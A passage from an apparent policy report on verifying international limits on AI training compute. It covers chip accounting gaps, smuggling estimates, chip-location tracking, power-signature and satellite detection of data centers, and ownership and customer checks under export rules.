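If these were H100s, the missing 3,000 could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about eight days. But the gap could also be a counting error. Suppose the shipped and declared totals each have a standard error, or typical error, of 1%. That is 520 accelerators for the first and 450 for the second. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is:

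√(520² + 450²) ≈ 688

The gap is 4.4 times this error. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. The inspectorate should ask the operator for an explanation and probably send a team.

At a site ten times larger, the same 3,000 accelerators would be too small a gap to detect. Suppliers might have shipped 520,000, with 477,000 declared and 40,000 explained in other ways. The combined error would then be about 7,060, making the gap 0.4 times the error. If the inspectorate investigated only gaps of at least three times the error, this operator could hide about 21,000 accelerators without triggering an investigation. That many H100s could finish the banned run in little more than a day.

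Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plants. They compare the amount of material that should be at a facility with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A plant that handled 8 tonnes a year with a 1% measurement error would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's figure.

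Accelerators are easier to account for than plutonium in powder or liquid because each one is a separate object that can carry a serial number. If suppliers gave the inspectorate a list of serial numbers, inspectors could match it against the hardware on site instead of subtracting one total from another. They would then know which chips were missing. The error would also no longer grow with the size of the site, so for the largest sites the list would be much more useful than a slightly more accurate total. Matching serial numbers would also stop an operator from getting the same accelerators counted twice by moving them between sites.

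The other deductions also need checking. In the example, the operator could make the gap disappear by claiming to have retired 5,000 accelerators instead of 2,000. Uncertainty can also weaken the result when the operator is honest. If the figure for chips in transit could easily be wrong by 750, the combined error rises to about 1,020 and the gap falls to 2.9 times the error. The gap would still justify questioning the operator, but it would be much weaker grounds for an accusation.

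The example also assumes that suppliers know which site their chips went to, but more often they know only which company bought them. If an operator with 20 sites has a gap of 3,000 chips, the inspectorate can't tell from purchase records alone which site to visit, and visiting all 20 might only confirm that the chips are somewhere else.

Imports and on-site counts differ widely for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. A 1% error in each figure would explain only a few thousand of the 50,000 difference. A gap this large is a very good reason to inspect, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. The remaining chips could, for example, be in storage or at a site Nvidia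 didn't visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

Trade statistics allow a similar comparison between countries. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such gaps can also have innocent causes. If a Malaysian company ships servers through Singapore, for example, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia.

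Mismatches may also be routine, as they are in the chemical trade declarations that the OPCW compares. In that case, inspectors would learn almost nothing from a mismatch alone. They would learn much more from the size of the gap and whether it persists after the operator has had a chance to correct the records.

### How complete the records are

Public records identify the owners of most accelerators but the locations of few. Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It has matched only about 3 million, or 15% of the world total, to the facilities that house them.

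These figures seem to be H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips would differ.

Of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

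A limit of a million H100s is not very reassuring, because that many could fill 1,000 hidden sites with 1,000 accelerators each. Each site could complete a banned run in a little over three weeks.

The 15% figure understates what a determined inspectorate could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could check in public sources. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses another list, of AI supercomputers, and estimates that it represents 10% to 20% of global computing capacity. A government with access to company records could surely identify a larger share than either list.

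Even the ownership data are estimates. Epoch AI has no access to vendors' order books, so it estimates total sales from their reported revenue, chip prices and media reports, then divides the total among owners. The results are good enough to show that five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, but not to reconcile the accounts of one operator, let alone one site. Epoch AI also credits rented accelerators to the cloud company that owns them, so the data don't show who is using them.

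### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling to China is the best-studied case of accelerators that disappear from the records. American export rules have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Researchers can't count the smuggled chips directly, so they extrapolate from known cases.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
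| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Grunewald and Fist draw on reports by six news outlets and on Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. As Epoch AI explains, their model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The ranges are 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips, which is close to the model's median estimate. The uncertainty in the result comes mostly from the number of chips per seller.

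Epoch AI uses a similar model of the Chinese market for one of its two estimates, which has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The other starts with a database of chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers that figure to account for claims that may be false or exaggerated and raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000. Its combined estimate averages the two, with more weight on the one based on the database.

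The two methods agree fairly well, but neither is very reliable. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database, and no court has established what happened in either. The share of smuggling that investigators detect is mostly a guess. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. For the same number of chips found, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as many smuggled chips as a rate of 80%.

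ChinaTalk's estimate isn't really independent either, because it builds on the CNAS figure for 2024. All three groups rely on overlapping news reports. Their agreement makes a total in the hundreds of thousands plausible, but three separate measurements would give more confidence.

Trade records alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly half a percent of the value in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

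Customs data will miss most diversion unless the inspectorate combines them with sales records and counts at data centers. A gap tends to show up at the company that bought the chips, but the chips may be in another country. Inspecting the buyer can confirm that they are missing, and its shipping records may then show where to look next.

### Tracking chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that an agreement should rely mainly on tracking accelerators through the supply chain, and less on searching for secret data centers. They give four reasons. Developers may learn to train one model across many small data centers, so that no single building stands out. Secret data centers may be hard to find anyway. Accelerators are closer to the activity that governments want to control. Only a few companies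 make accelerators, so inspectors have few places to watch.

The proposed method is to locate every chip once and track it from then on. Governments would declare their existing chips and inspectors would count them, while monitors at the factories would record new ones. Security cameras could then show whether anyone removed chips from a data center. Inspectors could start this right away if states let them in.

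Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in several parts of the world, and each reply time would set a limit on its distance from that server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheat could delay a reply but couldn't make the signal travel faster. The main weakness is the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself. Anyone who extracted the key could use another device to answer from an approved location.

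The United States is moving towards tracking exported chips for its own purposes. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify where advanced chips are after export. A House committee approved a version by 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options for complying.

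In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that act, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The committee's version of the bill gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, makes a fair criticism of the inspection option. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and an operator who knew the date could move equipment before the auditors arrived.

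The chip industry's trade group, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia announced it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

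The software collects data from servers and sends them to an Nvidia service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works on Nvidia's last three generations of chips, but only the newest two can prove cryptographically that they are genuine. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing, and that the software covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far. That is a small fraction of the world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

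These rules would give an international inspectorate only part of what it needs. The bill covers chips that leave the United States, but according to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power that companies have added since 2022 is in the country. An agreement that tracked only exported chips would leave out most of the world's supply. An American company would also hold the Fleet Intelligence data, and China would be unlikely to accept that company's word as proof of American compliance.

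Tracking is weakest for chips sold before it began. Monitors at the factories can register every new chip, but they can't trace the old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if tracking of new chips worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when a country joined the agreement. That search could still fail, and the million or so H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for would be outside the system from the first day.

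Older chips will eventually wear out, and they will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. But faster new chips do not make it harder for older ones to reach a fixed limit such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. As training methods improve, a hidden cluster of old H100s could even become more useful, because it would need less computation to train an equally capable model.

The first round of declarations is therefore the most important one to check against supply-chain records. The inspectorate could ask chip designers and server builders for records of their past sales, with serial numbers where they still have them, and compare these with what each operator declares on joining. The longer governments wait to ask for these records, the more chips will have changed hands without being recorded.

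## What can power use, heat and satellite images reveal?

Accelerators that an operator leaves out of a declaration still need electricity, and almost all of that electricity turns into heat that the site must remove. An inspectorate could look for signs of both from outside the building. These signs don't give an accurate count of accelerators, and they are much harder to notice at smaller sites.

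### From accelerators to megawatts

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts (MW) and 5,000 draw 3.5 MW. The servers around them also contain processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per accelerator. Scher and Thiergart similarly estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW. Cooling and losses in the building's electrical equipment add to the total, but the accelerators rarely all run at full power, which reduces it:

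expected power = accelerators × server power per accelerator × building overhead × average load

| | 5,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone, at 700 watts each | 3.5 MW | 70 MW |
| Complete servers, at 1,275 watts per accelerator | 6.4 MW | 128 MW |
| With 20% more for cooling and losses (an assumed figure) | 7.7 MW | 153 MW |
| At an average load of 75% (also assumed) | 5.7 MW | 115 MW |

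Newer accelerators each use more power. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra accelerators, which began shipping in 2025, at up to 1,400 watts each, so 100,000 of them draw up to 140 MW before any overhead. Each one also does more than twice as much work as an H100. The inspectorate therefore has to know which accelerator models a site contains before it can estimate how much power the site should use.

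Working backwards from power use to the number of accelerators is much less precise. Suppose a meter shows 115 MW at a site that contains only H100s. If the average load could be 60% to 90%, and the building overhead 10% to 40% (invented ranges), the site might hold anywhere from 72,000 to 137,000 accelerators. Records of the site's cooling and workload would narrow the range, but probably not enough to reveal a few thousand extra. An operator that hid 3,000 H100s among 45,000 declared ones would raise power use by less than 7%. Suppliers' records are a better way to find a gap of that size.

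Total energy use is also a poor guide to what a large site has computed. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting energy into an approximate number of FLOP, but warn that this might reveal only large violations. Based on the server and overhead figures above, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on H100s uses about 850 megawatt-hours. The site with 100,000 accelerators uses that much in seven or eight hours. This is about 1% of its monthly electricity use, so a banned run of that size could not be identified from the monthly total.

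### Three kinds of power anomaly

A power anomaly is a mismatch between a site's measured power use and what its declaration implies.

| Anomaly | Possible violation | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| More power than the declared accelerators could use | Undeclared accelerators | New hardware under test, batteries charging, inefficient cooling in hot weather, non-AI computing in the same building |
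| Far less power than the declared accelerators should use | Accelerators moved to another site | Low demand, repairs, unfinished installation, on-site generation, batteries discharging, more efficient new hardware |
| A change in pattern with no declared change in use | Unlicensed training | A software update, a new customer, batteries that smooth the load, new cooling controls, a change in non-AI work |

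To detect excess power use, the inspectorate should compare the reading with the most that the declared hardware could use, because a busy month can easily push power above the expected average. At full load, 45,000 H100s use about 80 MW, including a generous 40% for overhead. If the site draws 100 MW, something else is using at least 20 MW, and the operator should be able to show inspectors what it is.

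A shortfall is harder to interpret because the power may come from outside the grid. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis was receiving 150 MW from the local utility in May 2025 but also had gas turbines on site, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A meter on the grid connection would not have measured the turbines' output, so the inspectorate would need to measure every source of power, including batteries. If a shortfall persisted for months even with every source counted, the operator should explain it, since few companies buy expensive accelerators and leave them idle.

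Changes in pattern are the most ambiguous of all, and their value depends on how well a meter can distinguish training from other work.

### Can a meter recognise training?

Training repeats a short cycle in which the accelerators work out how the model should change, exchange their results and update the model. Inference, which means running a finished model, involves no update, and this affects the current an accelerator draws.

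In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference, and 250 of non-AI work or an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into these three categories with 97% accuracy, even when they came from AI models absent from its training data. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. The current dips during the update, apparently because it consists mostly of moving data in and out of memory.

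A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so even 97% accuracy would produce about 500 wrong labels per accelerator. An inspectorate would therefore have to ignore isolated readings and look for persistent ones.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested continuous monitoring of this kind with 23.4 hours of recordings, also from one H200. Kimpson trained the detector only on declared work, and it raised an alarm if three out of five consecutive windows looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson mixed into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. But one false alarm is far too few to estimate the rate with confidence, and all the AI work in the test used a single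 small model.

The detector also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson used only recordings of text generation, both for the detector to learn from and to set its alarm threshold, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that mistake at once. When Kimpson added idle periods to the recordings that set the threshold, but not to those that the detector learned from, it missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms. Inspectors could find this fault by testing the detector on windows of known training. The faulty version flagged 0.17% of these windows, and the working version flagged all of them.

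Accelerators also have built-in sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used readings from these sensors to classify 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others. They reached about 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, although the detection rate fell below 50% for the hardest disguised training. The method needs no extra equipment, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could falsify them.

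All of these methods require access to individual accelerators or their software. They could help an inspectorate decide when to return to a site, but not which site to visit first. A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install and would reveal less about the operator's business.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what such a meter could detect. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators compute and then communicate in step, about once a second, and the whole site's power use rises and falls with them. The rhythm drifts as parts of the system slow down or recover. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 59% of those with slight drift. A method that follows the changing rhythm detected at least 96% of runs at every level of drift, using five minutes of data and a 1% false-alarm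 rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A utility meter that records one total every 15 minutes could not detect the rhythm.

These results come entirely from simulated data. The main training run accounted for 90% of the simulated site's peak AI power, so the method may do worse with a small run at a busy site. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five minutes would mean about three false alarms per site per day, which an inspectorate would have to reduce by combining readings over longer periods. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can set off the detector. Large batteries could flatten the rhythm completely, and operators have ordinary engineering reasons to smooth their load.

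Even a perfect detector would show only that training was under way. That would matter at a site declared for inference, but at a declared training site the inspectorate would still not know which model the operator was training or whether it had a licence. Until someone tests the method at a real data center, an unusual reading could justify questions or an earlier routine visit, but hardly an accusation.

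### What satellites can see of a data center

Satellite images show much of the equipment that keeps accelerators running, but not the accelerators themselves, which are inside the building. At a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, analysts can identify cooling and power equipment at a typical large site. Cooling towers appear as blocks with large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, look like rows of boxes with smaller fans. Substations are usually flat lots full of thin steel frames and transformers, and backup generators stand in neat rows beside the main hall. Designs vary, and in hot countries the substations may be indoors.

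Satellite images are especially useful during construction. Analysts can follow a site as builders clear the ground, lay foundations, put up the steel frame and roof, and install cooling and power equipment. Before the roof goes on, the floor layout may suggest how many rows of servers the building will hold. An inspectorate could use construction progress to estimate when a declared site will start operating, and time its first visit accordingly.

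Companies' own announcements are less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steel still appeared to be only nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its timetable also slipped. It first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then in April said the initial phase would be complete in December 2026.

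Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the company had permission for only 15. By October, a satellite image showed 12. An inspectorate could compare declared and visible equipment in the same way, although counting turbines is much easier than measuring how much computing they support.

Epoch AI goes further and estimates a site's power from the number and type of its cooling units. For Colossus it calculated 200 to 500 MW, a wide range that includes the published expected capacity of 300 MW. At the full-load figure in the table above, 200 MW would run about 130,000 H100s and 500 MW about 330,000. One match is weak evidence for the method, and the check was not fully independent because the Federation of American Scientists' author had worked on Epoch AI's image analysis.

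Some errors arise because analysts can count a cooling tower's fans but can't see how fast they turn, so Epoch AI has to assume typical performance. Some Amazon data centers may show no clear cooling equipment at all, and a substation beside a data center may serve a different customer. A substation's size can still help analysts estimate how much power it will supply. At Colossus, a new substation looked about as large as one with a planned capacity of 150 MW, which suggested that it would supply a similar amount. The utility's later figures supported this estimate.

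Once a site is complete, visible-light images show little about whether its accelerators are running. Infrared images might do better, because running accelerators give off heat. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared particularly promising for finding concealed sites, but the Federation of American Scientists proposes it only as a subject for future research. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. That should be fine enough to pick out hot buildings and large equipment, but factories and power plants are hot too. Without tests on known data centers, an inspectorate wouldn't know how often infrared images would mislead it.

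### How small can an undeclared site be?

Large sites are hard to conceal because they need a lot of electrical equipment. Scher and colleagues rely on this for part of the search in their draft agreement. They point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines of large power users, and that burying a line would take a long time and leave visible signs of construction. They would also have inspectors visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody had converted them into data centers.

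For international verification, they rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. For clusters of 1,000, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful, give power monitoring no rating, and put more weight on supply-chain records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers. Their plan is still ambitious, as authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

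Scher and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about finding secret sites. They think a state that already had the accelerators could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, each using about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Existing data centers could supply that much power, and they cite an estimate that about 500 worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. Naval reactors are another possible source, and the United States has at least 100 of them. A state that linked 20 hidden clusters could train one model on 100,000 H100s. They suggest the state might accept this even if it made training 30% more expensive.

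The two positions, both from works with Aaron Scher as lead author, differ less than they seem to. The draft agreement uses satellite images and power use mainly to find clusters of 10,000 or more, while the warning is about a state that deliberately keeps its clusters below that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why detection gets harder at about this point. They equate 10,000 H100s with roughly 10 MW, slightly less than the server ratings imply. A site of that size could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside such a small building would look odd. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre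 shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This test is the main evidence for a detection limit of about 10 MW, and they acknowledge that it is only one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

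With electricity records, the problem is that many innocent buildings have similar demand. Data centers, smelters and many cryptocurrency mines all use power steadily day and night. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. If the threshold were 1 MW, the list of possible sites would also include large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. An inspectorate that could make a few hundred visits a year couldn't check them all. A state could also keep a site out of the records by generating its own power.

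The table combines these findings with the time each cluster would need for a banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming its chips run at half of the H100's peak speed. The last column is a judgement based on the sources above.

| H100s at the site | Server power | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 128 MW | 6 hours | Very good normally; hiding it would be difficult but possible |
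| 10,000 | 13 MW | 2 days | Good if nobody hides it; uncertain otherwise |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 5 days | Poor if a state hides it |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 23 days | Poor even if nobody hides it |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 231 days | Almost none |

Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a site too small for satellites to find reliably could break the rules within weeks. Detection would be much more useful under a higher limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A single site with 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to reach that limit, which would give the inspectorate a long time to find it. But 20 hidden clusters of 5,000 H100s, linked without any loss of efficiency, could do the same run in about eight months.

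More efficient accelerators will also make detection harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that accelerators' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, or roughly tenfold over five years. A 10 MW site, about the smallest that satellites can now find reliably, would then have the computing power of 100,000 H100s and could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in an afternoon.

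## What do ownership and customers say about a site?

Satellite images can show where a data center is, and a meter can show roughly how heavily it is used, but neither can identify who owns the accelerators or who is using them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate things to verify. Company records and customer contracts mainly help verify the user.

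### Six parties at one site

| Party | What it controls | What it could give inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The land, and sometimes the building | The lease and building permits |
| Building operator | Power, cooling and physical access | Entry to the halls, electricity records |
| Accelerator owner | The hardware | Serial numbers, purchase records |
| Cloud seller | Customer accounts | Customers' names and the computing time they bought |
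| Tenant | The software on the accelerators | An account of what it is computing |
| Final controlling owner | One or more of the other companies, through shares or votes | The chain of ownership |

A large cloud company may fill several of these roles, but the parties can still be in different countries. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If the claim is true, the US government was a customer of a site that an American company ran in Bahrain. Bahrain could admit inspectors, but Amazon would hold the customer records, and the US government might object to sharing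 them. The claim about the customer is weak evidence because it comes from the attacker. Outsiders often have nothing better, since cloud companies rarely publish who uses a particular building.

### A registry of 775 projects

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to find out who operates data centers outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, and searched Google and industry databases when it found nothing clear. They reviewed all the data by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a reported value of $360 billion.

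| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
| China | 8% | 5% |
| The host country, if not China | 10% | 11% |
| Any other country | 12% | About 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run few of the projects, but they account for about 75% of the investment in projects whose operator is known. An inspectorate could therefore learn a lot about foreign sites from the head offices of a few American companies, if the United States allowed it.

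These shares are rough. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing power, and many projects didn't report their investment. They also expect the sample to miss a lot in China, where public information is scarce. One entry may cover several buildings, and some planned projects had probably not announced an operator yet.

An inspectorate couldn't simply treat missing information as suspicious, because so many sites have gaps in their records. If its list of sites resembled this registry, "no identified operator" would flag 53% of them. Even if every violating site were in that group, a flagged site would be only 1.9 times (1 ÷ 0.53) as likely to be in violation as the average site. Foreign involvement would be an even worse indicator. Richardson and colleagues found a foreign government or company in 537 of the 775 projects (69%), so a site flagged this way would be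 at most 1.4 times as likely to be in violation as the average site.

### Which ownership facts could count?

A good ownership indicator has to be uncommon, and there has to be some reason to connect it with cheating. A recent change of control is a reasonable candidate, because new owners may use a site differently and the last inspection checked their predecessors. But companies in a fast-growing industry often buy each other, so the sensible response would be to ask for a new declaration and perhaps bring forward the next routine visit.

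A hidden beneficial owner (the person or company that ultimately owns or controls a business) deserves more weight as a risk indicator if the operator refuses to name it. An honest operator can usually fill a gap in public records by answering a question. An operator that refuses may be protecting a commercial secret, but it could give the inspectorate the name in confidence.

A company with no business record is also worth a closer look if it suddenly buys thousands of accelerators. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the servers went to China through "cut-out" companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. But the AI boom has produced many genuine new cloud companies that also have short records and large orders.

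Links to a sanctioned firm are harder to use because somebody has to define both "link" and "sanctioned". The BIS, the American export-control agency, keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that exporters generally need a licence to supply. Its Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The rule adds stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another would reach the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026).

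The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed firm owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, the rule covers A and therefore B, although the listed firm's indirect share of B is only 25%. If the listed firm owned 49% of A, the rule would cover neither company, even if the firm controlled A's board. An inspectorate would do better to ask who controls a company as well as who owns its shares.

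The rule was not in force in December 2026. BIS published it in September 2025 and suspended it that November under a trade truce with China. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, without changing the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) adds that exporters must still act on Red Flag 29, one of the agency's warning signs about ownership.

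The Entity List also depends on American policy. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, counts 143 additions in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Smugglers can set up new companies in far less than six months, so a list that stops growing soon misses some of these companies. An international inspectorate would need its own list, perhaps of companies it had caught breaking the agreement.

Other ownership facts, such as the country of a company's headquarters, the country that hosts the site and the passports of the directors, are only proxies for nationality. A simple test is whether the same fact would look suspicious in a company from any other country. A refusal to name the owner would look suspicious in any company, but a headquarters in Beijing or Texas would not.

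American export rules use nationality openly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), advanced accelerators need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the agency thinks the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. Judging companies by nationality may suit a policy designed to keep computing power from China. In an agreement that China had joined, it would be inaccurate and unfair, because it would flag compliant and cheating companies alike.

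### What customers add

The same rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to regulate data centers by their customers. Before it, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced accelerators, but many seemed free to rent them in other countries. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.

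National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit. Running at half their peak speed, those chips would take about a month to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. The chips and their servers would draw about 1 MW, far below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can reliably find a site. For sites of this size, a customer contract may therefore be a better lead than a satellite image.

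The supplier must obtain the data center's own checks on its customers, including who owns them, to show that it did not know of a forbidden customer. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. The limit also applies across linked data centers and to changes of customer after delivery, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States.

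An inspectorate could ask similar questions without asking where the customer comes from. The most useful is probably how many accelerators the largest tenant rents, because a training run needs many at once. If 100 tenants each rent 100 H100s at a site with 10,000, each would need at least about 231 days to complete a banned run alone. If one tenant rents 8,000, it could do so in about three days. A site with such a large tenant is therefore more important to inspect, though the tenant's size is not evidence of cheating.

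The BIS says that a 2023 rule already covered data centers used mainly by a Chinese company, with a 50% share of the site as the test. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable.

A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) has the skills for a forbidden run and a motive to get ahead of its rivals. But it is the most obvious suspect, and inspectors under an agreement would probably watch its main sites closely anyway. They would learn more from the tenant's identity at a site that otherwise looked unimportant, such as a small data center declared for scientific computing.

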